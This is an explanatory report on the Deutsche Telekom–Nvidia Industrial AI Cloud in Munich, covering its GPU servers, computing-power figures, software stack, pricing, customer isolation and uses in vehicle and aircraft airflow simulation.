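# Industrial workloads on the Deutsche Telekom–Nvidia Industrial AI Cloud in Munich

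## The Munich data centre and the work it was built for

The Industrial AI Cloud is a computing service that Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, runs from an underground data centre in Munich. Customers rent time on nearly 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia instead of buying and housing their own. The service opened in February 2026. It is intended mainly for manufacturers, who can use it to test designs by simulation, build computer models of their factories, train robots and develop AI programs with their own data. T-Systems, the Deutsche Telekom subsidiary that sells the service, says on its product page, *Industrial AI Cloud*, that start-ups, public authorities and research institutions can rent it too.

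Nvidia supplies the GPUs (the chips that do the computing), the networking equipment and AI software, according to its post on the partnership. Polarise, a German data-centre company, took on the specialised infrastructure, which it describes as everything from the concept and the power supply to the rack (Polarise, 2025). SAP and Siemens contribute business and engineering software. Accounts differ slightly on who runs the finished site. Deutsche Telekom's opening release, *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich* (Kühn), names Deutsche Telekom as the operator. According to *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, from the German technology news site heise online, Polarise installs and operates the hardware. Both can be true if Polarise looks after the machines while T-Systems runs the cloud service on them and deals with the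 customers. None of these accounts identifies the servers' owner.

Nvidia (2025) announced the project in Paris on 11 June 2025, with 10,000 GPUs and a list of manufacturing uses. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia presented it in Berlin that November, when construction was already under way, and Deutsche Telekom opened the site on 4 February 2026. At the opening, heise online found the first servers already rented out but the four computer rooms far from complete, so the figure of 10,000 describes the full build-out and not the first day. (In November 2026 Deutsche Telekom announced an expansion with newer chips.)

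The first stage cost about €1 billion. In Deutsche Telekom's release for the Berlin presentation, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, Schindera calls the project a one-billion-euro partnership, and heise online attributes the sum to Deutsche Telekom and its partners. Neither source gives each company's share. Deutsche Telekom described the project as a purely private-sector initiative. It is separate from the European Union's programme for "AI gigafactories", a set of much larger data centres. *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025), a T-Systems flyer for prospective customers, contrasts the two, giving 2027 as the target date for the gigafactories and describing that as too long to wait.

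The Industrial AI Cloud occupies the former data centre of the bank HypoVereinsbank in the Tucherpark, a business district beside the Eisbach stream. The building extends over more than five underground floors. The builders gutted it and kept the shell, which was faster than building a new one. Water from the Eisbach cools the servers, and Deutsche Telekom plans to heat the surrounding district with the servers' waste heat.

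### GPUs, simulation, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores, each suited to long chains of varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers. One type of server in Munich has two CPUs with a total of 112 cores, compared with 24,064 in a single GPU of the type used there for graphics. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, where the colour of each pixel is a small separate calculation. Many other problems can be divided in the same way, including most of those the Industrial AI Cloud was built for.

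Engineering simulation is one of them. To find how air flows over a car, a program called a solver divides the space around the car into small cells, often many millions. It calculates the pressure and speed in each cell from the values in the neighbouring cells, then repeats the calculation, either until the values settle or once for every small step of time. A GPU can work on thousands of cells at once. A crash simulation applies the same principle to small pieces of metal instead of cells of air.

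AI models need a different calculation, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those parameters from data. The network makes a prediction about an example, and a program measures the error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The program repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or spot a scratch on a part. A single inference takes far less computation than training, but a busy service runs inference all day.

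Simulation and AI also differ in numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits and a 32-bit number about seven. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Fewer bits mean less memory, less data to move and more calculations per second, but coarser rounding. A solver may repeat its calculation many thousands of times, and small rounding errors can build up until they distort the result. Engineers have therefore traditionally used 64 bits, dropping to 32 where the method allows. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better. Developers commonly train them with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and run some finished models with 4-bit ones.

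### The two kinds of server

Deutsche Telekom installed two types of Nvidia server, which suit different jobs. The DGX B200 is for training and heavy computation. According to Nvidia's specifications, it holds eight B200 GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,440 gigabytes in total, and draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. Direct links between the GPUs let them work almost as one large chip.

Many jobs need more than eight GPUs. In *Germanys first AI factory for manufacturing*, Abolhassan (2026), the chief executive of T-Systems, describes "over a dozen" SuperPods. Each joins 512 GPUs, the equivalent of 64 DGX B200 servers, through InfiniBand, a fast network for linking computers. The network connections run at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, less than a tenth of the speed of the links inside a server, so programmers try to keep the heaviest exchange of data among GPUs in the same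 server.

The groups matter because training a large model takes more memory than one server has. Abolhassan gives models of 700 billion or more parameters as an example of what customers can train there. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 700 billion parameters takes up 1,400 gigabytes and would only just fit into one DGX B200. Training takes far more memory because the program also stores a correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to about 11,000 gigabytes, or the memory of eight servers, before counting the working data. A SuperPod has about 92,000 gigabytes.

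The second type is the RTX PRO Server, which uses RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. A server takes up to eight of them, according to ASUS's *What is NVIDIA RTX PRO™ 6000 Blackwell Server Edition?*, and each has 96 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as a B200. Each also has 188 ray-tracing cores, which the B200 lacks. These circuits calculate the paths of light through a scene to produce realistic images, which makes the GPU the natural choice for walking through a virtual factory or generating camera pictures for a simulated robot. It also handles inference with models small enough to fit in its memory, and simulations for which 32-bit numbers are precise enough.

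Deutsche Telekom's releases do not give the number of GPUs of each type, but we can estimate it from the SuperPods. These consist of DGX servers, so a dozen would contain 12 × 512 = 6,144 B200s and leave up to about 3,800 GPUs for the RTX PRO class. *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?* (Hirschfeld, 2026), a Deutsche Welle video report, gives a more exact count of 14 groups, which would mean 7,168 B200s and up to about 2,800 RTX PRO GPUs. That count comes from an AI-written summary of the video that a journalist edited, so it deserves some caution, although it agrees with "over a dozen". On either count, B200s make up well over half of the site's GPUs.

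Electricity use gives a rough check on the total number of chips. Twelve SuperPods at full load would draw about 11 megawatts, and 3,800 RTX PRO cards at 600 watts each would draw another 2.3. Abolhassan puts the ratio of the site's total power to the power used for computing at 1.2, so the site would draw about 16 megawatts. With 14 SuperPods, it would draw a little over 17. Both results fall within the 15 to 20 megawatts that heise online estimated for the site, so the total is plausible, but the check doesn't show which of the two splits is correct.

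In November 2026, Bernhard reported in the trade-press article *Ausverkauft* ("Sold out") that, according to Abolhassan, customers mainly want the Blackwell chips, while the cards "of the other class" are harder to sell and need more explaining. Nvidia's Blackwell generation also includes the RTX PRO cards, so Abolhassan was presumably contrasting the B200 with the RTX PRO. If so, demand is weaker for the cards meant for factory models and robot simulation.

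Besides the servers, Schindera lists about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of storage, 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and four outside connections of 400 gigabits a second each. Together the connections could carry 200 gigabytes a second, enough to fill the storage in a little over a day. Most customers will be limited by the connection out of their own factory.

### What 0.5 exaFLOPS means

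Deutsche Telekom says the site has up to 0.5 exaFLOPS of computing power. FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and an exaFLOPS is a million teraFLOPS. Divided across 10,000 GPUs, 0.5 exaFLOPS is 50 teraFLOPS per GPU.

The number means little without a precision, and neither Kühn nor Schindera gives one. The manufacturers' specifications help narrow it down. The B200 speeds in the table come from Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides to Lenovo's servers. For the RTX PRO 6000, the 32-bit speed comes from the datasheet by Nvidia (2025) and the others from a third-party database, HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Full Specs*. All are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and they exclude the gain from skipping zeros, which can double the advertised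 figure. The last column is an estimate for 6,144 B200s and 3,856 RTX PRO cards.

| Precision | One B200 (teraFLOPS) | One RTX PRO 6000 (teraFLOPS) | Whole site (exaFLOPS, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 37 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| 32-bit | 75 | 120 | 0.92 |
| 16-bit, for AI | 2,250 | 234 | 14.7 |
| 4-bit, for AI | 9,000 | 1,870 | 62.5 |

The official figure of 0.5 exaFLOPS is probably the 32-bit speed of the B200 GPUs alone, though Deutsche Telekom has not confirmed this. That speed is the closest match, at 0.46 exaFLOPS with 12 SuperPods, 0.50 with 13 and 0.54 with 14. The figure is too high for 64-bit arithmetic, where the 10,000 GPUs would reach only 0.37 exaFLOPS even if all were B200s, and far too low for AI arithmetic, where seven of the several hundred DGX B200 servers would be enough to reach it at 4-bit precision.

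Heise online describes the figure as computing power "for AI algorithms", but the site's AI computing power at 16-bit precision is about 30 times higher. Kühn's release also applies the figure to AI, saying that 0.5 exaFLOPS would let all 450 million people in the EU use an AI assistant at once. That would give each person about 1.1 billion operations per second. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the size planned for Soofi, a European model in training on the cloud, needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one word or part of a word if it uses all its parameters. Each user would therefore wait about three minutes for each word or part of a word. At the 4-bit speeds in the table, the wait would fall to about a second and a half, which is still slow but closer to the pace of a conversation.

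For a manufacturer with a 64-bit solver, the relevant performance figure is the smallest one, about a quarter of an exaFLOPS for the whole site, and the B200s provide nearly all of it. An RTX PRO card is faster than a B200 at 32-bit precision but about 20 times slower at 64-bit, so an engineering company has to know which precision its software uses before it can choose a server.

Schindera also writes that the site raises Germany's AI computing power by around 50 percent. Heise online instead describes the increase relative to the AI capacity that customers could book in Germany at the time, a narrower base that would exclude machines reserved for their owners' use. Neither gives the baseline in FLOPS, so readers cannot check the percentage.

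### The intended workloads

Schindera's release lists digital wind tunnels, virtual crash tests, models of factories, robot development and language models as uses for the cloud. Abolhassan's longer list includes drug development and hospital workflows, and the T-Systems product page adds quality assurance and the prediction of machine faults. The table covers the main industrial uses and language models. The precisions are typical, and the server choices are based on the specifications above, not on any allocation published by T-Systems.

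| Intended workload | Kind of computation | Usual precision | Better-suited server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual wind tunnels and crash tests | Solver working through many small cells | 64-bit or 32-bit | DGX B200; RTX PRO also possible at 32-bit |
| AI models that predict simulation results | Training on earlier solver results, then inference | 32-bit or 16-bit | DGX B200 for training, either for inference |
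| Digital models of factories | 3D graphics with ray tracing, simulation of moving parts | 32-bit | RTX PRO |
| Robot training | Simulated physics and camera images, plus training of the control network | 32-bit and 16-bit | Both together |
| Training of large language models | Training across hundreds of GPUs | 16-bit or 8-bit | DGX B200 in SuperPods |
| Assistants, visual quality checks, fault prediction | Inference | 16-bit to 4-bit | RTX PRO for smaller models, DGX B200 for large ones |

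## The software customers run: Nvidia, Siemens and SAP

These jobs need software to divide the work among the GPUs, keep each customer's data separate and run the simulation or AI task itself. Engineers call the layers of such a service its software stack, which runs from the building and chips up to the program on the user's screen. *Jetzt oder nie* ("Now or never"), a set of slides for a Hamburg IT conference (Anderl, Bienert and Piechnick, 2026), divides the Munich cloud into five layers. The table lists them from the top down, with their main suppliers.

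| Layer | Main suppliers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Siemens, SAP, specialist software companies | Performs the task, such as simulating a part or checking an order |
| Business platform | SAP | Connects AI and new programs to an organisation's records |
| Computing | T-Systems, Nvidia | Provides GPUs and storage and shares them among customers |
| Data centre | Deutsche Telekom, Polarise | Houses, powers and cools the servers |
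| Connection | Deutsche Telekom | Carries data between the customer and Munich |

Few jobs need all five. An airflow simulation can run directly on the computing layer without SAP software, while an assistant that answers questions about invoices may need SAP's platform but very little GPU time.

### T Cloud and Nvidia's software

T-Systems sells its cloud services as T Cloud. Abolhassan lists four versions: Public, Private, Sovereign and Industrial AI, which is the Munich service. T Cloud Public offers ordinary servers and storage in shared data centres in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. Deutsche Telekom plans for it to match the core functions of the big American providers by the end of 2026. T Cloud Private gives each customer a separate system.

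Customers can combine T Cloud Public with the Munich GPUs. EDAG, a German engineering company, will run its factory-planning platform on T Cloud Public and also use the GPUs, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026*. This arrangement suits such a platform, which has to store projects and manage users all day but needs GPUs only for drawing and simulation.

In a June 2026 interview, the T-Systems manager Björn Weidenmüller said that Nvidia pays for the chips, while T-Systems has the exclusive right to use, operate and market them (Dutch IT Channel, *T-Systems kiest voor het partner-ecosysteem bij uitrol AI Cloud*). That would make Nvidia an investor in the project as well as its supplier, although Weidenmüller did not say who legally owns the hardware. Polarise, which equipped the building for T-Systems, became a competitor in October 2026 when it launched its own AI cloud,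 with a chat assistant and access to ready-trained models (Polarise, 2026). It also counts the Tucherpark site among its own data centres.

Nvidia's software comes in three main parts, which Deutsche Telekom (2025) named when it presented the project: CUDA-X, AI Enterprise and Omniverse.

CUDA-X is Nvidia's collection of ready-made GPU routines for operations that many programs share, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or solving thousands of equations at once. The developer of a solver can call these routines instead of rewriting the program for each new generation of chip, but a program built around CUDA-X needs substantial changes before it can run on another company's GPUs.

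AI Enterprise is a package of tested and supported software for training, adapting and running AI models. T-Systems includes it in the Munich offer, along with Run:ai, a scheduler that assigns GPUs to jobs. For example, a manufacturer might rent 64 GPUs and reserve 40 for its simulation team and 24 for its AI team. If the simulation team's GPUs are idle overnight, Run:ai can assign them to the AI team until the simulation engineers start work.

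Omniverse is a set of tools for building 3D models of machines and factories. It uses OpenUSD, a file format that lets objects from different design programs appear in one scene. Companies such as Siemens build applications on Omniverse, so most factory planners will never open it directly. In *Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Industrial AI Cloud*, Hacker describes Omniverse and AI Enterprise as fully integrated into Deutsche Telekom's cloud.

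### Which Siemens products are on sale

Siemens supplies most of the named engineering software. According to Deutsche Telekom, Siemens' chief executive said in November 2025 that the company would both use the cloud itself and sell software from it as a service. Under the partnership, Deutsche Telekom will be among the first to test Siemens' designs for future data centres.

The main product is Simcenter, a family of programs that simulate physical behaviour such as airflow. Siemens also announced GPU-based simulations, Digital Twin Composer, and AI copilots (assistants that help engineers use its software). The two accounts from the opening disagree about how much of this was ready. In Kühn's release of 4 February 2026, the Siemens board member Cedrik Neike said the offer was "not a promise for the future" but already a reality. A day later, Abolhassan described Simcenter as part of the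 offer but wrote that the other three would follow "in the coming months". Abolhassan's account is the better guide because it addresses the products individually.

Simcenter was available, but GPU-powered simulation, the main reason to run it on a GPU cloud, was still to come. Both statements can be true because Simcenter contains many programs, some of which run on ordinary processors. A manufacturer would have to ask T-Systems which programs could use the GPUs and from what date.

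Digital Twin Composer was at an early stage when the cloud opened. *Siemens Unveils Digital Twin Composer for the Industrial Metaverse* explains that it combines a factory's design data, such as 3D drawings and building plans, with live data from sensors, machine controllers and production software. Siemens presented it in January 2026. According to the press release, which the research firm CIMdata reproduces, it was available only through early access for selected customers.

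Siemens has made more progress with AI assistants. By October 2026 it was offering its Eigen Engineering Agent to more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal, the program engineers use to write instructions for factory controllers. Siemens did not link the assistant to the Industrial AI Cloud in its announcement, so it may not run there.

Simcenter is the only Siemens product with good evidence of being on sale on the Munich cloud. Siemens was one of the companies that demonstrated uses of the cloud at a trade fair in April 2026 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026), but a demonstration does not mean that customers can order the product. As of August 2026, T-Systems' product page mentions Siemens only as a partner that integrates its software and names no Siemens products. Digital Twin Composer, the GPU simulations and the copilots may have gone on sale since February, but these sources do not confirm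 it.

### SAP and the two meanings of "Deutschland-Stack"

SAP, Germany's largest software company, makes programs that track orders, invoices, stock and staff. In Munich it provides the Business Technology Platform, which lets an organisation connect those records, write its own programs around them and add AI. For example, an AI assistant that spots a late delivery and drafts a replacement order has to read the stock list, find approved suppliers and check that the employee using it may spend the money. The platform gives the assistant access to those records and applies the employee's permissions.

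Kühn assigns the "infrastructure and platform level" to T-Systems, whereas Anderl and colleagues attribute the platform to SAP. They use "platform" to mean different things. T-Systems' platform manages servers, storage and GPUs, and SAP's sits above it and manages business data.

This explains why the SAP agreement has little to do with engineering. The Business Technology Platform doesn't calculate airflow or the strength of a part, and the solvers that do so don't need business records such as invoice approvals. Public bodies have few products to simulate but many payments, staff records and applications to process. They also face strict rules on where they may keep such data, which makes a German-run service attractive. Kühn names public institutions and internal security first among the intended customers, followed by industry and smaller companies. Abolhassan also mentions government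 and national security.

Like SAP, SupplyOn is bringing manufacturers' business processes, rather than engineering work, to the cloud. In June 2026 T-Systems announced that SupplyOn, a network through which 140,000 industrial companies deal with their suppliers, would connect its platform to the Industrial AI Cloud. AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, are to take over supply chain tasks involving orders and deliveries.

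Deutsche Telekom and SAP call their joint product the "Deutschland-Stack". The German government uses the same name for a national programme to give federal, state and local authorities a common set of digital tools with open standards, so that their systems can exchange data and depend less on foreign suppliers. Kühn's release uses the name for the commercial product in the main text but gives the government's definition in the glossary. T-Systems uses "Germany stack" more broadly, for the whole Munich service, including Siemens' software.

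Authorities could choose the Telekom–SAP product to carry out part of the government's programme, but the shared name is not evidence that they have. Buying the product does not make a company part of the programme.

### Three ways to buy

Abolhassan describes three ways to use the cloud. Customers can rent GPUs alone, rent them with pre-trained AI models, or buy a finished application that T-Systems manages. Customers need fewer specialists as T-Systems takes on more of the work, but they also have less freedom to choose their own software.

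Renting GPUs alone suits organisations with their own programmers, such as the team training the language model Soofi. T-Systems' product page and sales flyers don't list a price per GPU or per hour, a minimum rental period or a notice period. The November 2025 flyer only advertises a "great price". Kühn writes that customers can book flexibly, from pilot projects to permanent production systems. The only contract with a published value is Soofi's, which Deutsche Telekom describes as "worth tens of millions". Without the number of GPU hours, other customers can't work out a price from that figure.

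The same flyer advertised a fast start "without lead times", but in November 2026 Bernhard reported that the Munich capacity was sold out. New customers who want many GPUs may have to wait for the expansion, which will cost just under €250 million.

T-Systems does publish prices for ready-trained models. Customers send text to a language model over the internet and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. T-Systems' *Plans & Pricing* lists three standard plans, but the company has since issued a newer version of the page, so the current figures may differ.

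| Plan | Minimum spend per month | Example limit on requests per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | €1,000 | 300 |
| Professional | €3,000 | 600 |
| Agentic | €5,000 | 1,000 |

All three plans have the same example prices of €0.20 per million input tokens and €0.65 per million output tokens. At those prices, a manufacturer would pay a little under a tenth of a cent to summarise a maintenance report with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The minimum spend of €1,000 would cover more than a million such summaries a month, so for a small company the minimum matters far more than the price per token. The larger plans have higher limits and give access to more capable models.

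Customers on these plans share the hardware, and T-Systems commits only to keeping the service reachable, so the limits don't guarantee any speed. A factory that needs an answer within a fixed time can reserve hardware for a fixed fee and negotiate a guaranteed response time, but it has to ask for a quote.

These prices also don't necessarily apply to computing in Munich. T-Systems runs the open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on T Cloud in Germany, but doesn't say at which site. It forwards requests for closed models to Microsoft or Google. A customer who chose the service to avoid American providers would have to check who runs each model.

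Managed applications have no common price list, which is normal for software that the seller adapts to each customer. One example is software from the American company ServiceNow for handling internal requests and approvals. Converge Digest (2026) reports that T-Systems provides the consulting, licences, hosting and operation. The software runs on T Cloud, and most of its work needs no GPU. For engineers, T-Systems offers services with PhysicsX, a company whose AI models predict simulation results.

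### How customers get private clusters

Several companies, some of them competitors, can use the Munich site at the same time, so each needs a cluster (a group of servers working together) that the others cannot reach. In October 2026 vCluster Labs announced in *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* that it had helped Deutsche Telekom put Nvidia's DSX OS into operation there, so that any organisation could have its own private AI cloud. "Private" here means separated from other customers inside the shared data centre, not installed on the customer's premises.

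DSX OS is Nvidia's software for running a data centre full of GPUs as a service. Operators combine it with other companies' programs. *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another provider that uses DSX OS with Rafay's software to keep customers separate and automate server management. In Munich, vCluster's software helps with this work.

vCluster builds on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many servers. A Kubernetes cluster has a control plane, which keeps a list of the programs that should be running, assigns them to servers and restarts them if they fail. If all customers shared one control plane, none could safely have full administrator rights, because a change by one could affect the rest. A complete set of control servers for every customer would be safe but wasteful. vCluster instead runs a small control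 plane for each customer as a program inside a larger cluster. Customers can then install software and change settings as if they had the whole system to themselves.

Customers with separate control planes may still run programs on the same server, where a flaw in the operating system could expose one customer's programs to another's. vCluster Labs therefore offers "private nodes", which are whole servers that belong to only one customer's cluster. The servers also need separate networks. Software from Netris (2025), which works with vCluster's, configures the network so that one customer's servers cannot contact another's. vCluster Labs says its vMetal product prepares physical servers, assigns them to customers and later converts them for new uses. These are options in vCluster's general design, and the configuration in Munich may differ.

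vCluster and Run:ai have different jobs. vCluster keeps customers apart, and Run:ai shares out the GPUs among one customer's own teams. Both were in place by late 2026, but Run:ai had been part of the offer from the beginning.

### One job from start to finish

A pump manufacturer might want to know how a new housing would change the flow of water. It could begin with a workshop in which T-Systems works out how many GPUs and which other services it needs. T-Systems' *Industrial AI Cloud workshop* (2026) outlines the procedure. The companies then agree on a price and a period.

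1. T-Systems assigns servers to the manufacturer. The management software creates a control plane, adds the servers to it and closes their network to other customers. The manufacturer's administrator receives the login details and decides which engineers may use the cluster.

2. An engineer uploads the 3D design over an encrypted connection. A 2-gigabyte file takes 16 seconds over a line that carries one gigabit per second, assuming that nothing else is using it.

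3. The engineer opens the simulation program, which asks a licence server for permission to run. Commercial licences often limit the number of simultaneous jobs or the number of processors, so extra GPUs don't help if the licence doesn't cover them. Neither Kühn nor Abolhassan says whether customers can bring Simcenter licences they already own.

4. The scheduler finds free GPUs and starts the solver. The program saves its progress at intervals, so a hardware fault costs only the work done since the last save.

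5. The engineer examines the result. With 100 million cells, ten 32-bit values per cell and 200 moments in time, the full result takes up 800 gigabytes and would need nearly two hours to download over the same line. It is quicker to view the flow on a graphics server in Munich and download only the images and the pressure curves.

6. The manufacturer keeps the cluster for the next design or gives it up. If it gives it up, T-Systems has to erase the data and prepare the servers for another customer.

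## Simulating vehicles and aircraft

Vehicle makers simulate airflow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD) so that they can compare many shapes before building one, as the pump manufacturer does. Lower air resistance saves fuel and gives an electric car a longer range. Crash simulation lets engineers test a car body in hundreds of crashes before building the first prototype. Manufacturers also test a vehicle's software, such as automatic braking, by driving a simulated vehicle through simulated traffic.

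### From a car's shape to its drag

The engineer starts with the car's 3D design, closes the gaps between panels and removes details too small to matter, such as screw threads. The engineer then places the car in a virtual wind tunnel, a box of air many car lengths long, sets the speed of the incoming air, and makes the ground move and the wheels spin.

Next, a meshing program fills the box with cells. Air sticks to the car's surface and reaches full speed a few centimetres away, so the cells near the surface must be very thin. Far from the car, they can be half a metre wide. BMW runs many such simulations a day, each with up to 100 million cells, according to Nvidia's *Siemens Builds the Industrial AI Operating System*.

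The solver applies conservation laws to each cell. Mass is the simplest. Suppose air moves at 30 metres a second into a cube with sides of one centimetre. About 3.6 grams enter through the front each second. If only 3.4 grams leave through the back, the other 0.2 grams have to leave through the sides, because air at these speeds hardly compresses. Momentum follows a similar rule:

change in momentum = momentum flowing in − momentum flowing out + pressure forces + friction forces

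For fast aircraft or hot engines, the solver also balances energy.

The calculation is difficult because every cell depends on its neighbours. A typical solver first estimates the air speeds from the momentum rule. These estimates usually break the mass rule, with too much air entering some cells and too little entering others. The solver then raises the pressure in the overfull cells to push air out, and corrects the speeds. It repeats these steps until both rules hold closely enough. A separate formula, the turbulence model, estimates the effect of eddies smaller than a cell.

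A steady simulation computes one average flow, but the real flow behind a car keeps changing as eddies form at the rear edges and drift away. A transient simulation follows these eddies in small time steps. Air moving at 40 metres a second crosses a 5-millimetre cell in 0.125 milliseconds, and a time step of about that length lets the solver follow an eddy from cell to cell. Simulating two seconds of flow then takes about 16,000 steps, each with its own rounds of pressure correction, so transient simulations need far more computation than steady ones.

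To find the drag, the program multiplies the pressure on each small piece of the car's surface by the area of that piece, keeps the part of the force that points backwards, and adds friction. The upward part of the force is the lift, which holds up an aircraft but reduces a car's grip. Engineers usually compare shapes by their drag coefficient:

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × drag coefficient × frontal area

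A car with a drag coefficient of 0.25 and a frontal area of 2.4 square metres meets about 470 newtons of air resistance at 130 kilometres an hour, and needs about 17 kilowatts to overcome it. Lowering the coefficient to 0.24 saves about 0.7 kilowatts, or 4 percent. Aerodynamics engineers spend much of their time on improvements of this size, so a simulation with an error of 10 percent is of little use to them, even if it runs quickly.

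### How memory and communication limit the speed

The solver does the same arithmetic in every cell, which suits a GPU, but the cells also have to fit in the GPU's memory. If it stores two kilobytes per cell, a model with 100 million cells takes up 200 gigabytes, slightly more than one B200 GPU can hold. A DGX B200, which has eight of these GPUs, could hold about 700 million cells.

Memory speed usually matters more than arithmetic speed. A B200 can read about 8 terabytes, or one trillion 64-bit numbers, per second, and can perform 37 trillion 64-bit operations in the same time. It would have to use each number about 37 times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Flow solvers use most numbers only a few times, so the circuits are idle much of the time.

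The third limit is communication between GPUs. When several GPUs share a simulation, each takes one block of cells and has to exchange values with the GPUs that hold the neighbouring blocks. If eight GPUs share 100 million cells, each block has 12.5 million, and about 2.6 percent of them lie on its surface. With 512 GPUs, a whole SuperPod, each block has only about 195,000 cells, and 10 percent lie on the surface. Each GPU then has little to calculate between exchanges, and most of the exchanges go over the slower network between servers.

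A carmaker with a whole SuperPod would therefore get more out of it by simulating 64 designs at once, one per server, than by spreading a single design across all 512 GPUs.

### The BMW and Volvo tests

In the best-known result, Siemens (2025) reported that its airflow program, Simcenter STAR-CCM+, ran transient simulations of entire BMW vehicles 30 times faster with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia specifies the hardware as Grace Blackwell, which combines the GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. The DGX B200 in Munich has the same generation of GPU but uses Intel processors. Neither Siemens nor Nvidia states how many GPUs BMW used or what hardware they were compared with.

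BMW's gain looks smaller after accounting for cost. In a talk covered by Digital Engineering 24/7, a speaker named Pegler said BMW's simulation throughput tripled for the same cost. This is compatible with a 30-fold speedup if, for instance, the GPU system cost ten times as much as the older one. Neither Siemens nor Nvidia published prices, so the factor of ten is only an illustration. Pegler added that GPUs help most with long transient simulations on large meshes.

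Volvo Cars' test has a much clearer baseline. Its engineers simulated the electric EX90 in Fluent, an airflow program from the American company Ansys. *Ansys Speeds Up Volvo EX90 Aerodynamics Simulations With NVIDIA GPU-accelerated CFD* (Slagter, 2025) reports that eight Blackwell GPUs ran the simulation 2.5 times faster than 2,016 CPU cores, enough to fill 18 servers with 112 cores each. The two systems cost the same, so the GPUs also provided more speed per euro of hardware.

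Slagter also says the total time fell from 24 hours to 6.5, which is a factor of 3.7, not 2.5. The new run takes 5.5 hours of solving on the GPUs and one hour of meshing on ordinary processors. If the factor of 2.5 applies to solving alone, the old solver run took just under 14 hours, which leaves about ten hours for meshing and other steps. Slagter credits "workflow optimizations" as well as the GPUs, and these would account for the rest of the saving. Volvo could now run three or four simulations a day instead of one.

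Published speedups depend on the choice of baseline. Exxact, a company that builds computers for engineers, reports that eight older H100 GPUs ran STAR-CCM+ 20 times faster than a single 96-core processor on a model with 57 million cells, and 25 times faster on a larger one. Volvo's speedup was much smaller, but its baseline was 2,016 cores. Nvidia, in its account of Siemens' software, instead equates one B200 server with more than 10,000 processor cores on a steady simulation with 458 million cells. The same result could be described as about 100 times faster than a 96-core processor, or about five times faster than Volvo's baseline.

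The table converts each result into the number of processor cores that one GPU replaces, assuming that the B200 server had eight GPUs and that doubling the number of cores doubles the speed. The second assumption slightly favors the processors.

| Simulation | GPUs | Baseline | Published result | Cores replaced by one GPU (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW vehicles, transient, STAR-CCM+ | Grace Blackwell, number not given | Not given | 30 times faster | Unknown |
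| Volvo EX90, Fluent | 8 Blackwell | 2,016 cores | 2.5 times faster | 630 |
| 458 million cells, steady, STAR-CCM+ | 8 B200 | Over 10,000 cores | Equal speed | Over 1,250 |
| 57 million cells, STAR-CCM+ | 8 H100 | 96 cores | 20 times faster | 240 |

The table shows that a modern GPU can replace several hundred CPU cores in airflow simulations, even where the advertised speedup is only 2.5 times. It doesn't show that STAR-CCM+ is faster than Fluent, because the differences in the last column come partly from the programs, the cars and the age of the processors.

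All of these results come from the software and chip suppliers. The BMW and Volvo tests also predate the Munich cloud, since Ansys and Siemens published them in April and June 2025. Volvo's result is the better guide to what a customer could expect there, because it involves a complete production car and a known number of GPUs. However, the cost comparison doesn't apply to cloud customers, because it uses the price of buying hardware and they rent it.

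### Aircraft and the first figures from Munich

Aircraft simulations use the same method but are harder. An airliner cruises at about 80 percent of the speed of sound, and the air over its wings moves faster still. At these speeds air compresses noticeably and can form shock waves, where the pressure jumps within a fraction of a millimetre. The solver has to include the energy equation and use very small cells at the shock waves. Each helicopter blade cuts through air disturbed by the blade ahead. The mesh around the blades has to turn with them, and the simulation has to be transient.

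Two European aircraft companies already use GPUs for this work, though nothing connects either of them to the Munich cloud. Leonardo, an Italian manufacturer, runs Fluent on GPUs for its civil helicopters and tiltrotors (aircraft whose rotors tilt forward in flight), according to Nvidia. Ascendance, a French company, cut its simulation times by a factor of 20 with Fidelity, an airflow program from Cadence, but Nvidia gives no baseline for that figure.

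T-Systems has published its own figures for the Munich cloud. In their Hamburg slides, Anderl and colleagues promise the aerospace industry simulations "up to 100 times" faster and up to 70 percent fewer prototypes, but they don't name an aircraft, program or baseline. As the B200 example shows, a factor of 100 could mean only that one GPU server replaced one ordinary processor. It could also refer to AI models that predict simulation results much faster than any solver can compute them.

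In March, five weeks after the opening, Anderl (2026) wrote in *From pilot projects to value creation* that the cloud lets a leading German car manufacturer simulate the complete redesign of a truck in days instead of months. Anderl doesn't name the manufacturer or explain what the simulation includes. A redesign involves airflow, strength, crash behaviour, cooling and more, so the speedup could come from faster chips, from running these simulations at the same time or from replacing some of them with AI predictions. The article also repeats the 70 percent saving on prototypes, but applies it to engineering in general, so the figure looks more like a sales estimate than a measurement from one project.

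Neither T-Systems nor Siemens reports a measured airflow or crash result from Munich in these accounts. When Deutsche Telekom presented the project, Siemens' chief executive named Mercedes-Benz and BMW as customers that could run highly complex simulations there, but did not describe a completed test.

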